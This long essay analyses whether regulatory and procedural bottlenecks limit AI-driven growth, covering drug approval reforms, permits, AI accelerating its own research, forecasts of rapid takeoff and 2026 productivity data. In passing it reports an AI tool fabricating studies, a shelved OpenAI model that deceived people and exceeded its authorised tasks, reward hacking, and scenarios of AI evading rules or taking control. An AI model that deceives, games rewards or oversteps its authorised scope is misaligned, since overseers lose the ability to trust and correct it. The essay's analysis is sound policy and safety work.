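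The vaccines support Shulman's claim that voters want cures, but they also show how unusual the circumstances have to be. Heart disease killed about twice as many Americans in 2020 as Covid did, and it kills a similar number every year without anyone suspending the normal rules. People are used to heart disease, and there was no prospect of a cure within months. AI might bring a cure closer, but one that still needs five years of trials will look distant to voters even if a computer has already designed it.

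### The FDA tries to go faster

Outside emergencies, the FDA's attempts to speed up reviews have had mixed results. In June 2025 its commissioner, Marty Makary, announced vouchers meant to cut the review of drugs that served national priorities from 10–12 months to one or two. Companies with a voucher could submit their evidence in parts and talk to reviewers more often, and a panel of senior officials discussed each case.

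The FDA gave vouchers to 22 drugs and had approved 12 of them by November 2026, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Several approvals came at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have. One approval was for the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss. The first approval, for an antibiotic made in the United States, came less than eight weeks after the first vouchers, according to the dates in the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*.

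So a review can be much shorter when officials concentrate on it. But eight months is only about 7% of the ten years a typical drug takes. Officials also chose the drugs, and some might have moved quickly anyway. The cancer drug daraxonrasib, for example, had a voucher but took about as long as other breakthrough cancer drugs.

Makary, the official behind the scheme, left in May 2026, and the FDA has given out no vouchers since. One source told Reuters that the agency's leaders had told companies they could still apply but their applications would not advance. The health department maintains that the pilot is continuing. The scheme seems to have stalled after he left, although no legislature repealed it.

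Critics had objected to the scheme's politics as well as its speed. *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026) quotes the health policy professor Holly Fernandez Lynch, who called it "the worst of both worlds" because it risked political influence while perhaps saving little time. Others complained that it favoured companies that had met President Trump's demands, such as lower prices. RAPS's *DIA* reports that Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said the one- to two-month target was almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". If doctors and patients stop trusting approvals, a fast approval is worth less to the company that gets it.

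Staffing limits how far the agency could extend such treatment. Many employees left in 2025 through layoffs and early retirement, and *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports more than a thousand vacancies and a nominee for commissioner still awaiting confirmation. The FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025. During the pilot, one official said that some review tasks that used to take three days took minutes with Elsa. Other employees told CNN that it had made up studies. Neither account shows that whole reviews became faster, and a reviewer who has to check every reference saves much less than three days.

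### The early trials that moved abroad

A second American reform concerns the first tests of a drug in people. A company has to file an application with the FDA and can begin after 30 days if the agency doesn't object. Most of the delay comes before and after those 30 days. According to *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), the health department's reform plan, companies take an average of 380 days from requesting a preliminary meeting with the FDA to filing. Ethics review and contracts with hospitals can then take up to another 13 months.

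In the slowest cases, the whole process takes more than two years, and the FDA's formal review takes up less than 4% of that time. Some of the 380 days goes to laboratory work that companies would have to do under any rules. But the department thinks companies could save 6 to 12 months by skipping studies that the FDA doesn't need at this stage.

The FDA opened a pilot programme on 15 September 2026 (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). Companies will work with outside institutions, such as university hospitals, and get the agency's comments on each part of the application as it becomes ready. The FDA's 30-day review stays. Some of the largest time savings may come from doing the ethics review and hospital contracts during the FDA's review (Wicks, 2026, *FDA’s Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*). The pilot has no results yet because the first applications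 are due in 2027 (BioCentury, 2026, *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot*).

The pilot could also cause delays. *Make US INDs Great Again* (Harding, 2026) argues that the outside institutions add a layer of review without removing one. Harding, who works for a venture capital firm that invests in biotechnology, blames the FDA for applying its requirements inconsistently, which makes companies collect extra data to be safe. Ethics reviews and contracts also take longer than they did. Some trials used to give the first dose within days of FDA clearance, but now it takes at least one or two months and often more than six.

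Australia already does what Harding would like. For most early trials, an ethics committee, rather than the national regulator, reviews the plan, and the company only has to notify the regulator. One non-profit committee, Bellberry, handles about 40% of the country's ethics reviews, and hospitals use a standard contract that nobody can renegotiate.

The table compares the three countries using figures from HHS, Harding and Clinical Trials Arena's *US launches Operation Trailblazer to strengthen clinical trials*.

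| | United States | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start a first trial | 30 days for FDA review, then up to 13 months | Under 70 days from the final plan | Company must commit to starting within 12 weeks of applying |
| Average length of Phase I | 17 months or more | No figure | 7 months |
| Change in activity since 2020 | Applications down 10% | Phase I trials up 21% | Phase I trials up 94% |

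Faster approval has not obviously made Australian trials less safe. A brief from the Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI, 2026) describes the country's safety record as remarkable. But Harding warns that committees vary and that some reviewers have less experience. Phase I trials are also small, so they would seldom reveal a rare harm under any system. Australia also attracts trials with a generous tax incentive, so faster approval does not explain all of the growth in its trials.

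China's gains also have several causes. The government has invested heavily in biotechnology, and a Phase I trial costs 32 to 52% less there than in the United States. Researchers can start trials of some advanced treatments, such as gene therapies, more freely, though HHS notes weaker oversight and quality control. Most of China's growth probably didn't come from trials moving out of the United States. Phase I trials in China rose by 567 between 2020 and 2025, while American applications fell by 222, and those applications include drugs that companies had already tested abroad.

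Still, this is roughly a small-scale version of the competition Shulman describes. Companies moved a slow step to countries where it was faster, and the US government responded. The response took years, even though the United States risked losing a whole industry. China overtook the United States in Phase I trials in 2021, and the FDA's pilot opened in 2026.

Companies can move early trials abroad, because the FDA accepts human data from other countries, but not the final decision, because only the FDA can let them sell a drug to Americans. In revised draft guidance, the FDA explains when one large trial with supporting evidence may be enough to show that a drug works, which could let some companies skip a second Phase III trial. Skipping it would probably save more money than time, since companies often run the two trials in parallel.

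### Permits that software can issue

Software can issue some permits without an official's review. A 2022 California law requires most cities and counties to issue permits for ordinary rooftop solar panels automatically. Many use the National Renewable Energy Laboratory's program, SolarAPP+. An installer enters the design, and the program checks it against the building and electrical codes and issues the permit immediately if the design complies. An inspector still visits the finished system.

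The laboratory found that typical projects using the program in 2022 passed their final inspection about 13 working days sooner than those that went through the usual process. The program accepts only fairly standard designs, which may explain part of the difference. It uses fixed rules rather than AI, so any city could have done this years earlier.

Some of the longest delays come from disputes that no test can settle, such as whether a power line spoils a valley, unlike whether a solar panel's wiring meets the code. AI can help both sides in these disputes. A British service called Objector uses AI to find grounds for opposing a neighbour's planning application and to draft the letter. If officials have to answer every serious objection, cheap AI legal help could lengthen a review as easily as shorten it. Officials could use AI to answer objections too, but a public hearing still takes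 longer when more people want to speak.

### Who keeps the slow steps in place?

Silicon Continent argues that established firms and professions in Europe will defend the steps that give them work. In Germany, for example, a notary has to read the contract for a house sale aloud to the buyer and seller. An AI could explain the contract better and answer questions at any hour, but the sale would not be valid without the notary.

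Suppose a rule like this costs each of 80 million people 20 euros a year and the money goes to 7,000 professionals. Each professional gains almost 230,000 euros a year and has a strong reason to fight for the rule, while hardly anyone else will write to a politician over 20 euros. Shulman's argument works when the loss is large enough for ordinary voters to notice, but an economy can also lose a great deal through hundreds of rules that each cost a voter very little.

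Repealing one rule may also bring little benefit while the others remain. A country that starts with few rules avoids this problem, which is a point in Shulman's favour.

Workers can block automation without any law. Dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, and their new contract rules out fully automated terminals until 2030. But professions don't always win, at least when the government has already committed to a reform. In Utah, most members of the medical licensing board wanted to suspend an AI that renews prescriptions, but the state refused.

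Governments are also adding new human steps in response to AI. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, and reserved that work for licensed professionals. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks.

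Such a compact would slow growth more if people had to approve every important decision than if they only had the power to shut a system down.

Burnham's proposal would also test Shulman's claim that rivalry makes joint restraint difficult. Presidents Biden and Xi set a small precedent for such restraint in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement did not slow either country's economic growth, so it is weak evidence that they would accept one that would.

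### When speed did harm, and when delay did

Some slow steps prevent disasters. On 12 April 1955 the American government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine within hours of hearing that a huge trial had succeeded. During the trial, Salk's laboratory, a government laboratory and the manufacturer had all tested the vaccine for live virus. After the licence, the government relied mainly on the manufacturers' own tests. One manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, had failed to kill the virus in some batches. Its vaccine gave about 40,000 children polio, mostly in a mild form, paralysed about 200 and killed ten.

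A long delay in releasing the vaccine would have been worse. The United States had about 29,000 cases of polio in 1955 and fewer than 6,000 two years later, largely thanks to the vaccine. But batch tests take only weeks, so the government could have kept the tests it had used in the trial and still vaccinated millions of children that summer.

A rule that delayed testing did harm in February 2020, when Covid was beginning to spread in the United States. Hospital laboratories could normally use tests they had developed themselves without asking the FDA, but once the government declared an emergency on 4 February, they needed the agency's authorisation first. The official test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were faulty, and most laboratories had nothing else to use. The FDA dropped the requirement on 29 February, by which time South Korea had tested tens of thousands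 of people. Health officials could not trace the infections that went undetected in those weeks, though nobody can say how many deaths the delay caused.

Contrary to Shulman's argument, the emergency made the procedure stricter here, although the FDA reversed course within a month. The requirement had a purpose, because a bad test can send infected people home. But laboratories could have started testing at once and sent some samples elsewhere for confirmation, which is roughly what the FDA allowed at the end of the month. Unlike an injection of live polio virus, which nobody could undo, a doubtful test can be repeated the next day.

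## Does the brake reach AI research itself?

Researchers at an AI company can test a new training method without first getting approval from a licensing board, zoning committee or drug regulator. They need chips, staff and money, but the work happens on computers inside a few firms, and a small experiment can show within hours or days whether an idea helps. The field's closest equivalent to a clinical trial is a full training run, which takes weeks or months. But more chips can shorten it, because its length doesn't depend on how fast a disease progresses.

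AI companies have internal procedures, such as code review, meetings and decisions about who gets computing time, but they can relax these, as the software company did when it let AI review most of its code. The permits that affect AI companies most are for data centres and power plants. These permits limit how much computing power a company can get, but not what its researchers do with it.

### How AI speeds up the research that improves it

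AI models write the code for experiments, run the experiments and analyse the results. If that work produces a better model, the next round of research goes faster. But ideas also get harder to find, which works against this speedup.

In a simple model of these two forces, each doubling of all the research done so far doubles the efficiency of AI software r times, and each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do research twice as fast. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months and r is 1.2, the next two take 10.7 and 9.5 months, and progress keeps accelerating without any new chips. If r is 0.8, the next two take 14.3 and 17 months, and progress slows.

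Davidson's 2023 takeoff model adds investment and chip production to this loop. His central guess was that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do a fifth of them. Effective compute counts a better algorithm as if it were extra chips. Effective compute would have to grow roughly 21-fold a year to cross that gap in three years, which is about the median in his simulations. AI contributed little to AI research in 2023, so Davidson had to assume how strong the feedback would be.

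METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

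METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

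Doubling overall progress requires speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works through the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better software. If AI speeds up only the software, software progress has to become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
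2. Software progress needs experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, the speedup of the researchers has to be the square of that number, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the researchers may need a speedup of about 10 times just to keep up the new pace.

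Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which fits. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In the trial where AI slowed experienced programmers by about 19%, they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts within days of METR's assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. By this they mean AI so good that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

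They take METR's assessment to mean that AI alone has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. The table shows the main ways they get from that figure to a date.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
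| Extend the rise in the share of research tasks that Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each point of AI capability on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Run their full model and keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The five dates agree fairly well, but they are not independent evidence because they rely largely on data about one company, some of it staff opinion. The full model gives a later date if the forecasters also require AI's effect to have been small in May 2026.

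The group's forecasts were first too fast and then too slow, which also suggests wide uncertainty. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to 75%. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one they inferred in November.

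### Slow steps inside the laboratory

In 2025, Benjamin Jones, the Northwestern economist who doubted Davidson's forecast of explosive growth, applied the weak-link argument to research. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), he argues that research steps that are hard to improve become bottlenecks and limit what AI can add to the production of ideas. In AI research, machines may write the code while people still decide which experiments to run.

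How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), this time between coding and the rest of a researcher's work. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI makes coding instant but helps with nothing else. They can spend the saved time on their other work, so their output at least doubles. It rises at most fourfold if σ is 0.5 and at most 2.7-fold if σ is 0.3.

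Figures from Anthropic allow a rough test of σ. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, argues that this rules out a very low σ. If σ were zero, extra code would be useless without extra ideas, and code output could at most double. If σ were 0.3, AI would have to make coding about 114 times faster to explain the increase, and researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time on coding. Kwa finds that implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5. He also concludes that coding agents alone make researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

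The conclusion about σ is fragile because it assumes that an eightfold increase in code is an eightfold increase in real output. Kwa acknowledges that AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and that people now build things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. If half of the new code is padding, real output has risen fourfold, and a σ of 0.3 requires coding to be only about 16 times faster, which is not obviously wrong.

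Research judgement looks like the most likely bottleneck. In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI's acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Baig, Joren and Benton tested judgement directly in August 2026 with TASTE, in which a model chooses the better of two AI safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human experts. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

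These results conflict with the AI Futures Project's full model. In its median run, AI already matched a typical researcher's judgement in September 2026. But the test had only 92 pairs, and a model that guessed every time would score 60% or more about 4% of the time. TASTE also measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which proposal would work. And poor judgement is less of a handicap when experiments need little computing power, because a company can run them instead of relying on predictions.

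### Do experiments need more computing power?

A shortage of chips could limit the feedback loop even if researchers had no procedures at all. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests this rough formula:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

Ten times as much labour then makes software progress only 3.5 times as fast if computing power stays the same. In the simple model above, the loop would accelerate by itself only if r were above about 1.8, rather than 1. The true threshold is probably lower, because more efficient software also reduces the computing power that many experiments need.

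The formula assumes that σ between labour and computing power is one, so extra labour always helps. With the same weights, even unlimited labour would make progress only 2.2 times as fast if σ were 0.5, and 1.4 times as fast if it were 0.3. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in 2025 from data on four AI companies, but the data were compatible with almost any view of the loop. One method gave about 2.6, which means labour can easily replace computing power. The other, which accounted for the fact that useful experiments may have to grow along with the largest models, gave roughly zero.

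The acceleration at Anthropic doesn't settle the question because the company's computing power has grown too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that allowing for this growth cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's figure of 80% to less than half. Tadepalli also argues that a company has good reason to buy more computing power for experiments when its researchers become more productive, so the extra computing power might be an indirect effect of AI. In that case, the feedback loop depends on the company being able to keep buying more.

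The leading companies can currently increase their chip purchases faster than the world's supply grows, because they can take a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects that share to become much larger within a few years, after which their growth would depend more on how fast manufacturers can make chips. Permits for factories, power plants and data centres could then slow AI research, although indirectly and with a long lag.

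Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than most public estimates. But he also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true, because a company may need to run many experiments to find an algorithm that needs less computing power in the final training run.

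Kaplan's account makes a software-driven takeoff more plausible, because it means companies can improve their models quickly without ever-larger training runs. It is weaker evidence of how far they could go with a fixed number of chips. Epoch AI warns that some estimates of software progress could be wrong by almost a factor of ten, and that much of the progress may come from better data. Much of the measured gain may also come from a few algorithmic changes that help mainly in large training runs, in which case software progress would slow if computing power stopped growing.

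### Does testing before release slow the research?

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the model in September. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, at most about six weeks after the planned date for GPT-6.1. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

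The effect on research depends on whether researchers have to wait for testing to finish. Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every four months and uses each one to develop the next. If its researchers can't use a model until a month of tests is complete, the cycle takes five months and progress is a fifth slower. If they can use the model during the tests, the cycle still takes four months and only customers wait. The company loses a month's revenue from the new model, which could slightly reduce what it spends on chips.

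Most of the evidence suggests that companies don't wait for public release before using their new models. Anthropic's staff attribute their 12-fold speedup to internal models. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at the company's public models could still see one jump in an otherwise steady trend, while the internal models make the acceleration clear. Release tests can therefore widen the gap between what a company uses and what the public sees.

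OpenAI seems to have gone further. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote that the company paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A pause in training also delays internal use. So safety procedures can slow the feedback loop, but OpenAI imposed this pause on itself and could end it when it chose.

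Anthropic also has thresholds that depend on how much AI speeds up its research. One is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. The company said in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed a separate early warning threshold. If a company decides for itself when it has crossed a threshold, it can postpone whatever the threshold is supposed to trigger.

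### Limits that rival companies might agree on

The proposals of late 2026 would apply before a model is ready for release. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposes perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, and lower scores are better. Companies would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone.

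This would be a deliberate procedural bottleneck in AI research. It would limit internal use too, because researchers can't use a model that the company hasn't trained. The length of the delay would depend on the milestone, and AI could shorten it by helping with monitoring research.

Perplexity leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have done little to slow that progress. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards models for high-scoring outputs. That might be more dangerous, because models can learn to earn rewards without doing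 what people want.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue despite such a limit. Among models that anyone can download, capabilities at a fixed perplexity improved about half as fast (range 35 to 75%) as those of the best models overall. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress, which would return Anthropic to roughly its pace before October 2025. The companies would also put more effort into the later stages of training, so the real effect could be smaller.

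A limit on computing power for research would be harder to get around. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest restricting the computing power that companies may use to improve capabilities, whether through pretraining, reinforcement learning or internal experiments. If Tadepalli is right about how much experiments matter, this limit would slow the loop directly. But someone would have to decide which work counts, and companies would have a strong reason to relabel capabilities research as safety work or product development. Westover and Sheffield therefore prefer a definition that sometimes includes harmless work to one that misses work on capabilities.

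Enforcement is the weak point of all these proposals. Each company measures perplexity on its own private code, so the scores aren't comparable. OpenAI's essays name no outside body to check the scores. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

### How much warning would the economy give?

Procedures slow the rest of the economy much more than they slow AI research, so GDP growth might look ordinary until late in a capability takeoff. Some people conclude that this makes an abrupt change more likely. If Dourado is right that rules will keep AI from transforming housing, energy, transport and health, AI may change the economy little until it is powerful enough to get past the rules or to take control. People would then have few years of visibly faster growth in which to prepare. This is a good argument that the change would look more abrupt from outside, but it doesn't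 show that capabilities would rise more abruptly. They could improve gradually for years without much effect on growth figures because of the rules.

Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff includes a four-year doubling of world output, which requires growth of about 19% a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. If that happened, there would be no time for a four-year doubling first.

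People who expect a gradual takeoff reply that the change would show up in AI companies' revenue long before it showed up in GDP. Customers can use AI for programming and other office work without waiting for a regulator, and they pay more as it becomes more useful. Suppose you thought that AI's annual revenue before an abrupt takeoff could be anything from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. Once revenue passes $100 billion without a takeoff, four of the six steps have been ruled out. This cuts the odds of an abrupt takeoff by about two thirds, relative to a rival hypothesis that predicted high revenue all along. The objection is that someone can expect an abrupt takeoff from a new kind of AI without predicting anything about the revenue of the current kind.

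Revenue has given a clearer signal than GDP. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. The total can accelerate without any one company speeding up, because OpenAI has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth rises with Anthropic's share.

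If AI revenue were 0.3% of GDP and kept growing eightfold a year, it would reach 2.4% after one year and 19% after two. Someone following only GDP would notice little in the first year, so tracking revenue might give about a year of extra warning. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use revenue to forecast when AI will automate coding, although they prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

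Revenue gives less warning about models that companies keep for themselves. A model that only the company's own researchers use earns nothing directly, however much it speeds them up. If computing power is scarce, a company may move chips from paying customers to its own research, and its revenue would grow more slowly just as its research sped up.

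## What do growth figures and forecasts show so far?

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, nearly twice the second quarter's 2.2%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) release *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so output rose by about 1.1% over the three months. The rate varies widely from quarter to quarter, and was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, according to a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

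The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%, and Brown attributes the upward revision to the AI build-out, software investment and consumer spending. But a new data centre adds to GDP when companies build it, whether or not anyone later uses its chips. Imported chips add nothing at that point, because statisticians count them as investment and then subtract them as imports. So growth from building data centres shows that companies are preparing for AI, not that AI is doing more of the economy's work.

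Output per hour is a better guide. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That figure predates the revision to GDP, which will probably raise it. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose 2.1% (BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). Growth averaged 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, above the 1.5% average from 2005 to 2022 but below the 3.3% average during the computer boom of 1996 to 2004 (San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*).

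### Better technology or harder work?

Output per hour can rise without better technology if firms buy more machines or work their existing staff and machines harder. The San Francisco Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, tries to separate these causes. Its quarterly figures in *Total Factor Productivity* imply the following breakdown for the year to mid-2026.

| Source of growth in output per hour | Percentage points |
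|---|---|
| Running people and machines harder | 1.5 |
| More capital per hour and more skilled workers | 0.9 |
| Everything else, including better technology | −0.4 |
| Total | 2.0 |

The third row is negative probably because the first row is too high, not because American businesses became slightly worse at turning labour and capital into output. The bank can't observe effort directly, so it infers it from other data, such as hours per worker. Any overestimate of effort reduces the third row by the same amount. The figures also end in June 2026, before the strong summer. Still, they show no sign that AI had made the economy much more efficient by then.

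The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to sort the past 70 years into periods of fast and slow growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model estimated a 57% chance that the economy was in a fast period based on output per hour, but only 21% based on adjusted total factor productivity (TFP). When the bank's economists ran the model on data only up to 1997, the results were similarly inconclusive, even though the computer boom had already begun. So the weak figures don't rule out a boom now.

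Carollo, Crane and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, are more sceptical. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), they judge that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June, so it also doesn't cover the summer.

AI itself improved greatly over the same period. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd reports that by September models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics. Todd, who is more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of the year. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

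### How large an effect should there be by now?

Even a forecaster who expects AI to transform the economy by 2030 should expect little effect in the 2026 figures. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, cites a Census Bureau survey from late 2025 that found 18% of American firms used AI. Those firms employed 32% of workers, so larger firms were more likely to use it. But a firm counts as a user even if it only drafts a few emails with AI.

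For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI does 1.4% of all human work, weighted by pay. Using data on how people use Claude, they estimate that 14% of work is in tasks where people already use AI noticeably. They then multiply this by 10%, the share of the time they assume people use AI when they do those tasks.

If AI makes that work 35 to 57% more productive, as they assume, it has raised TFP by 0.25 to 0.4% in total. Spread over two years, a gain that small would be impossible to distinguish from errors in the data. The 14% is deliberately cautious and the 10% is partly a guess, but even if both were doubled, the total gain would be less than 2%.

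So the gap between AI's abilities and its effect on growth is mostly a gap in use, and at least four explanations fit it.

One possible explanation is an ordinary adoption lag. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users join. Carollo and colleagues find that AI adoption is growing rapidly, although most firms still use it lightly or not at all.

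Firms are also slow to reorganise after they adopt a new technology. Electricity is the standard precedent. Electric motors drove less than 5% of the machinery in American factories around 1900 and about half by 1920. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The big gains came in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and could rearrange the factory around the flow of work. The delay arose because owners had to learn what electricity was good for and few wanted to scrap a building that still worked, and permits had little to do with it.

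The statistics may also miss some of the gains. Someone who uses AI to plan a holiday or understand a blood test gets a benefit that hardly affects GDP. Firms also spend time redesigning their work around AI, which statisticians seldom count as investment. If that uncounted effort rose from 1% to 2% of GDP within a year, measured growth would be about one percentage point too low that year. The effort would have to keep rising at that pace to lower measured growth by the same amount every year. Mismeasurement could therefore hide modest gains but not growth of 10%.

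Computing shows that a technology can be widely used and still have a limited effect on growth. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. A productivity boom came about a decade later and faded after 2004, though computers kept improving. Computing also became so cheap that its share of business income, which peaked around the end of the 1990s, fell by almost a third. AI's share of GDP could fall similarly even as people use it more, so a small share would not prove that AI had failed to spread.

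The fourth explanation is procedural bottlenecks. They probably matter in housing, energy, transport and health, but they can't explain why an insurance office hasn't tried AI on its routine letters, since no law prevents it. Most of the work where firms could use AI but don't seems to be ordinary office work like this, so procedures are unlikely to be the main reason growth in 2026 wasn't faster. They could become the main constraint later, once firms use AI wherever they are free to.

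The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in this sector, which includes software, publishing and telecommunications, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. This could be because few jobs in the sector need a permit or a licensed signature, which would suggest that procedures slow growth elsewhere. But software firms also tend to adopt new software first, so an ordinary adoption lag in other sectors would produce the same pattern. The sector makes up about 5% of GDP, so even if its productivity grew ten percentage points a year faster than before, growth in the whole economy would rise by only about half a point.

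### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues work out what different assumptions about AI would imply for growth by the start of 2030. They don't predict which result will occur or attach probabilities to the results.

The model divides human work into tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each task into many instances, such as reviewing one contract. AI can help a worker with an instance or do it alone. Five assumptions determine most of the result.

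| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work in tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that AI use with no worker involved | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated one | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
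| TFP compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The direct gain in productivity comes from a short formula:

rise in TFP ≈ labour's share of income × share of work affected × frequency of use × gain per use

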